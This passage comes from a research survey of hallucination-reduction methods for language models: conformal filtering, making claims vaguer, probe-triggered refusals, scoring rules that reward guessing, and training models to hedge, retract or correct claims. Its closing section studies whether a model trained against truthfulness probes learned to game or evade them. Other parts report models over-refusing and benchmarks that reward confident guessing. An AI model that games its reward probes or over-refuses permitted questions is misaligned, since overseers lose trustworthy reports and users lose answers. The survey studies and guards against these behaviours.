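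Some of its advantage may come from better scores. Three other models, including DeepSeek-V3, rated each claim, so these results don't show how well a model could filter its own answer.

Even a good score loses a lot of true content under conformal filtering, because the cut depends on the highest-scoring false item in each answer. Suppose that every answer has five false items and that scores for true and false items follow two bell curves of equal width. The share of true items that survive is then:

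| AUROC of the score | 20% error allowance | 10% error allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 54% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 10% |

Associated hallucinations make this worse because they often score as high as correct items on probes and confidence measures, and one such error determines the threshold for the whole answer.

### Weaker promises and vaguer claims

A user may accept a few false items in exchange for a longer answer. For the biographies, Cherian and colleagues promised at most three false claims instead of none, because their scores predicted truth less well there. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried promising that a certain share of the kept claims would be true, but gained little. *IntroConformal* (2026) filters image descriptions with a target of at least 83% true claims on average.

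A stricter cut doesn't always lower the false discovery rate, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also notes. In the list of ten references, one of the five entries above 0.75 is invented, or 20%. Raising the cut to 0.80 removes a real reference, so one of the remaining four is invented, or 25%.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) avoids the exchangeability assumption by adjusting the filter as feedback arrives. In a small test with GPT-5.4-nano, the filter kept only 31.8% of claims, even with a lenient error limit of 30%.

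Another option is to make a doubtful claim less specific. A model may be unsure that Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897, but confident about the year. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) have a model rate each claim and write a series of vaguer versions of the doubtful ones. The software keeps the most specific version whose confidence exceeds the threshold.

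To compare this with removal, Goren and colleagues measure how much information an answer retains. If $N$ is the number of people in the database Wikidata and $N_c$ the number who fit a claim, the claim's information is

$$I=1-\frac{\ln N_c}{\ln N}$$

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" has an information score of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information. When both retained the same amount of information, answers with vaguer claims had a lower error rate than answers with claims removed. Across five models, the reduction averaged 21% for biographies and 13% for LongFact questions.

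Replacing a doubtful claim with a vaguer one works for details, but less well for invented references. "A paper by these authors from around 2004" is a useful fallback if the paper exists and only the exact year is doubtful. A made-up title has no vaguer version that would help anyone find a source.

### Stopping an answer when a probe fires

Obeso and colleagues used their probe to score each token as Llama-3.3-70B answered factual questions from the SimpleQA test. As soon as a token's score exceeded a threshold, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with a refusal such as "I don't know".

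Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but Obeso and colleagues report that meaningfully reducing hallucinations also removed about half the correct answers. They consider this impractical for users who expect both accurate and helpful answers.

Whether the filter loses too many correct answers depends on $k$. Out of 100 questions, the model answers at most about 24 correctly and at least 56 incorrectly. Losing 12 correct answers lowers the score by 12 points, and with $k=3$ the filter makes up for that if it also removes more than four wrong ones. For someone who needs reliable answers, losing half of the correct ones could be worthwhile.

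The test used single questions, so it doesn't show how much correct output the same probe would remove from a list. Stopping the whole list would probably be a poor choice. If the probe wrongly flagged 10% of real references, and its errors were independent, the software would interrupt 65% of lists of ten real references. Dropping only the flagged entries would lose one real reference in ten on average. Liu and Wang filter single claims this way, using stated confidence instead of a probe.

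### When one item depends on another

Removing a false item can leave a true one without support. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives an example from the proof that $\sqrt2$ is irrational. The step "$p^2$ is even" follows from "$p^2=2q^2$", so it makes no sense if a filter has removed the earlier step.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, adapt conformal filtering to such cases. They have GPT-4o draw a graph that links each claim to the claims it relies on. At every possible cutoff score, the software removes low-scoring claims and then any claim whose supporting claims are missing. Calibration uses the remaining sets of claims, and a set counts as correct only if each claim follows from the question, accepted facts and the claims before it.

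The order of these steps matters. Running the ordinary filter first and deleting unsupported claims afterwards would still give a coherent result, but the second round of deletions can remove more than the target requires.

On competition mathematics problems, the graph-based filter reached 90% correctness and kept close to 80% of the claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill the gaps. With a 5% error allowance, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% after graph-based filtering, but only to 26% after ordinary filtering.

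When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried the same with biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops, because facts about a person mostly don't follow from one another. Entries in a reference list are similarly independent, but within each entry, the authors, venue and year depend on the title. If the filter rejects a title as invented, it must also remove those fields, whatever their scores. If it rejects only the authors, it can keep the title, and a reader can look up who wrote the paper.

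Removing an item can also break the text around the list. For example, "the second paper extends the first" becomes wrong or meaningless once the first paper is gone. A language model can rewrite the passage, but *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that this may introduce new false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee for the finished text assumes that the rewriting neither adds nor removes a claim, so they suggest showing the reader the filtered claims next to the rewritten text.

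## Training a model to hedge, retract or correct single items

Training can change what a model writes about a doubtful item, whereas a filter works on an answer that already exists. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku credited the ImageNet paper to Andrej Karpathy in one answer. A model could hedge by adding that it isn't sure Karpathy wrote the paper, retract the entry by telling the reader to disregard it, or correct the entry by naming the real authors, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton.

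To hedge or retract an item, a model only has to detect that it may be wrong. To correct the item, the model also has to recall the right answer. An invented title has no right answer, so the model can only retract the entry or replace it with a different, real paper.

### Why test scores reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models keep guessing after training partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing beats declining whenever $p$ is above zero. The same applies to a doubtful detail inside a longer answer, since leaving it out earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper surveys grade this way. The exception, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10, but its guidelines may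 still rate "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains inventions.

OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini. But if each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 out of 100 and GPT-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, would score −4. Both would do better by declining every question, which would score 0.

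Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how the scoring rule affects a simple remedy, in which a model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary grading, the remedy reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the remedy raised every model's score at every error penalty tested. Without the remedy, the models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough, and all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 points.

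The argument proves what maximises a test score, but not how much test scores influence the models companies release. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini, so accuracy isn't the only thing developers care about.

### A request for exactly ten items

A request for ten references gives a model another reason to guess, because a shorter list looks like a failure to follow instructions. IFEval, one of the nine benchmarks, uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions. Xu and colleagues' prompt put models under the same pressure.

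In a constructed example, a model can recall seven real papers with certainty and has a 10% chance of being right with each further guess. It can stop at seven, add three guesses, or add the guesses and mark them as doubtful. These are the expected scores:

| Grading rule | Seven entries | Ten entries, guesses unmarked | Ten entries, guesses marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of real entries | 7 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
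| 1 point for exactly ten entries | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point if the list has ten real entries | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Share of entries that are real | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 point per real entry, −3 per false one, 0 if marked | 7 | −0.8 | 7 |

Only the last rule encourages the model to mark its guesses. Scoring by the share of real entries encourages it to leave guesses out, but too strongly, because a list with only one famous textbook would score 100%.

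The F1 score that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran use for ListQA balances the two concerns, and yet it encourages fairly wild guesses. If a list has $n$ entries, $r$ of them right, and the question has $m$ right answers, then $F_1=2r/(n+m)$. Adding an entry that is right with probability $p$ raises the expected score when

$$\frac{2(r+p)}{n+m+1}>\frac{2r}{n+m},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{F_1}{2}$$

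GPT-5.4 averaged 36.5 out of 100 without step-by-step reasoning. On a question where its expected score is 36.5, adding any entry with more than an 18% chance of being right raises that expected score.

### How often newer models hold back

Recent models differ in how readily they decline to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of Topaz and colleagues' requests for a single reference. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, rarely declined on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis. The website Live in the Future reports that it got 57% of the questions right and answered nearly nine in ten of the rest wrongly instead of declining, which is roughly 38 wrong answers and 5 refusals per 100 questions.

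Both results are about whole requests, so they don't show whether either model would stop at seven papers when asked for ten. A model that often declines single requests might still complete a list, because it can answer most of the request. In a direct test, the model would be asked for ten entries but allowed to give fewer, and the list would be compared with one where it must give all ten. The comparison would show how many false entries the model leaves out and how many real ones it loses.

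### Penalties during training

Penalising wrong answers in training doesn't automatically teach a model when to decline to answer. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. Each prompt stated a confidence threshold $t$, and a wrong answer lost $t/(1-t)$ points. The threshold had little effect on the trained model's behaviour. The model refused too often even at $t=0$, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

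Having the model state its confidence worked better. Wu and colleagues averaged the reward over all thresholds, on the assumption that the model answers only when its stated confidence $p$ reaches the threshold. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the averaged reward is

$$R=2pz-p^2=z-(p-z)^2$$

The model therefore earns a point for being right and loses the Brier score of its confidence.

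The same researchers applied this idea to the steps of a solution, highlighting doubtful steps instead of deleting them. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong claims improves when highlighted claims are excluded, averaged this over thresholds, and took the logarithm. The trained model scored 0.183 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.019. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio improved by about 20% and 2% respectively. Refusing whole answers gave the trained model a much larger gain of 0.806. One likely reason is that the researchers had no labels for individual steps and trained only on whether the final answer was right.

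### Hedging some claims and not others

LoVeC, by Zhang and colleagues, and Liu and Wang's CURE attach numbers to sentences or claims. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained models to express doubt in ordinary words, for example by writing that they aren't sure when someone was born. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question, and GPT-4o checks each claim in the answer by Min and colleagues' FActScore method.
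2. GPT-4o rewrites some of the false claims as expressions of doubt and leaves the true ones alone. This is the good version.
3. GPT-4o also writes a bad version, which expresses doubt about true claims and leaves the false ones alone.
4. The model learns to imitate the good versions. DPO then trains it to prefer the good version to the original answer, and the original to the bad version.

On biographies, the share of stated claims that were true rose from 51.9% to 71.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 38.8% to 65.4% for Mistral 7B. The average numbers of claims per answer, which the study gives for Mistral, show where the gain came from:

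| | Biographies: before | Biographies: after | LongFact: before | LongFact: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 17.7 | 12.3 | 28.4 | 21.8 |
| False claims | 27.9 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Expressions of doubt | – | 6.3 | – | 5.4 |

In the biographies, Mistral removed about 21 false claims but added only 6 expressions of doubt, so it dropped at least 15 false claims without comment. The biographies also became about a third shorter. On LongFact, it removed 6.6 true claims along with 2.5 false ones. With a true claim worth 1 point, that raises the total score only if each false claim subtracts more than about 2.7 points.

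Mistral's hedges also varied in quality. In the biographies, 81% of them concerned something the model got wrong when asked about it separately, compared with 55% on LongFact. Human raters also found heavier hedging less helpful, rating answers with a target of 20% doubtful claims above those with a target of 60%.

It isn't clear how far the models learned to recognise their own errors. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama on answers that Mistral had written, Llama's accuracy on biographies was 69.2%, only 2.2 points lower than when it was trained on its own answers. Perhaps Llama mainly learned which kinds of claim are risky, since 39% of its hedges were about dates. The two models may also have learned, and failed to learn, many of the same facts.

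### A benchmark that fixes the content

An open request for a biography lets a model skip the difficult facts. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by listing what each answer must cover. For example, an introduction to *The Godfather* has to give the director, producer, cast, release date, running time, language and awards. The benchmark has about 4,000 such requests on people, companies, films, diseases and astronomical objects. Each detail also has its own short question, and a detail counts as unknown to the model if it gets that question wrong in all five attempts.

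Ten models, all now outdated, rarely hedged when prompted to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. GPT-4 had the highest rate, hedging 6.0% of the details it didn't know, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hedged 1.0%.

Training in the style of LoGU raised this rate from 1.1% to 40.7% for Llama 3 8B, but the share of known details that the model stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%. The published rates imply that Llama knew about 62 of every 100 details. For every 100 details, training therefore added about 15 justified hedges and removed about 15 correct statements. The share of details that the model handled properly barely changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%. For Mistral 7B, that share rose somewhat more, from 46.9% to 52.0%.

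After training, 51.5% of the details that Llama stated without a hedge were right, down from 58.0% before. This is the opposite of the LoGU result. The questions differ, but a likely reason is that the models in LoGU could improve their accuracy by leaving things out, which UNCLE doesn't allow. A request for exactly ten references is more like UNCLE.

Yang and colleagues also trained Llama only on short questions, and it then hedged 38.6% of unknown details in short answers but only 13.4% in long ones. Teaching a model to decline single questions is therefore a poor substitute for training on long answers. Cheang and colleagues' refusal training also used single facts, and it mostly failed on associated hallucinations.

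### Probes as a source of reward

The live detector that Prasad and colleagues built is part of a larger method for training a model to deal with its own errors. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and they applied the method to Google's Gemma-3-12B:

1. As Gemma writes, one probe finds where each entity begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the entity is false.
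2. If that probability is at least 0.7, the software opens a separate prompt. It tells Gemma that a grader has flagged the entity and asks Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. Gemma writes a short passage that carries out its choice. One of these passages begins "actually, let me check that".
4. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate whether the passage resolves the error. They read the hidden states of the original, untrained Gemma as it processes the passage. The original Gemma also judges whether the passage is readable and specific enough.
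5. Reinforcement learning makes passages with higher scores more likely.

The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used web search to check about 5 million entities. Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas having Gemini judge every passage would have cost about $344,000 in web searches.

Probe scores were also better than Gemma's written ratings for choosing between passages. The untrained Gemma wrote 256 passages for each correctly flagged error, and the software picked one. Picking by probe score resolved 34% of the errors, while picking by written rating resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used Gemma's written ratings as the training reward, and the model invented more.

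Retracting is much easier to learn than correcting. Before training, Gemma replaced 4% of the correctly flagged errors with the right fact and properly retracted 13%. After 60 steps, it corrected 3% and retracted 50%. The reward rule favours corrections by capping the reward for a retraction at 0.65 and aiming for 60 corrections to every 40 retractions. After 360 steps, Gemma corrected 17% and retracted 36%, about the same total as at step 60.

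### The 58% reduction and its parts

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations than from the original Gemma. For this result, the trained model wrote 32 passages for each flagged entity, and the software inserted the best one into the answer before Gemma continued. The average counts per answer show how the parts add up:

| | False entities per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
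|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained Gemma, passages inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the errors that the passages resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

In the last step, the passages resolve 3.1 errors per answer but wrongly retract or change 0.9 true entities, which the researchers count as new errors.

The largest part therefore comes from text that Gemma writes after a correction, not from the corrected items. Prasad and colleagues suggest that having its own corrections in context makes the model more careful. The number of checkable entities per answer fell only from 63.6 to 59.1, so the model isn't simply writing less.

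Much of this effect doesn't require training. The untrained Gemma produced 31% fewer hallucinations with the same detector and its own passages inserted. Supervised training on labelled corrections and retractions raised that reduction to 39%. The reinforcement-trained model also reached 31% when the software recorded its passages separately instead of inserting them into the answer. It was allowed one attempt per flagged entity, and with the same limit, insertion gives about 57%. A tool that shows corrections beside a finished list would therefore lose nearly half of the benefit.

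These averages cover 999 prompts. Of these, 250 ask for citations, and the rest ask for biographies or for medical and legal information, so the effect on citations alone could be larger or smaller.

Training also made Gemma less likely to maintain true entities that the detector had wrongly flagged. It maintained 37% of them before training and almost none afterward. The published reward rule gives points only for retractions and corrections, so maintaining a true statement earned none. The model learned to respond to flags while relying on the detector to determine what was true.

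In about 3% of answers, a bad retraction disrupted the rest of the answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the trained Gemma first corrected a detail. It then wrote that it wasn't familiar with any such case, but kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

### Whether the model learned to satisfy the probe

A model trained against a probe may learn to produce whatever scores well, whether or not it is true. It could do this by changing its hidden states so that the probe no longer scores them correctly, or by writing text that the probe scores too highly.

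Prasad and colleagues run the reward probes on the original Gemma, whose weights never change, so the trained model can influence the reward only through the text it writes. The checks for readable and specific text rule out some ways of exploiting the reward, and a further penalty keeps the model's token probabilities close to those of a recent reference copy.

Several tests suggest that this worked. Gemini, grading with web search, found that the share of flagged errors that Gemma resolved rose from 17% to 52%, so the model didn't just learn to score well on the probes. Choosing the best of 32 passages worked equally well whether the probes ran on the original or the trained model. Gemini also rated the trained model's answers above the original's 50.9% of the time, which suggests that general quality didn't fall.

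The detector offers another check because it reads the trained model's hidden states. With nothing inserted, it caught 62% of the original Gemma's false entities and 61% of the trained model's, so training hadn't made errors noticeably harder to detect. With passages inserted, it caught 62% for the original and 56% for the trained model. Evasion could explain that drop, or, more simply, training could have removed the easy errors and left the ones that are harder to catch.

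The main weakness is that Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the results. If Gemma learned to write corrections that Gemini wrongly accepts, both the reward and the final score would rise. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report how often they agreed with Gemini. They also acknowledge that training beyond 360 steps might lead the model to evade the probes. Comparing the probes' scores with an unrelated grader's throughout a longer run would show whether they diverge.
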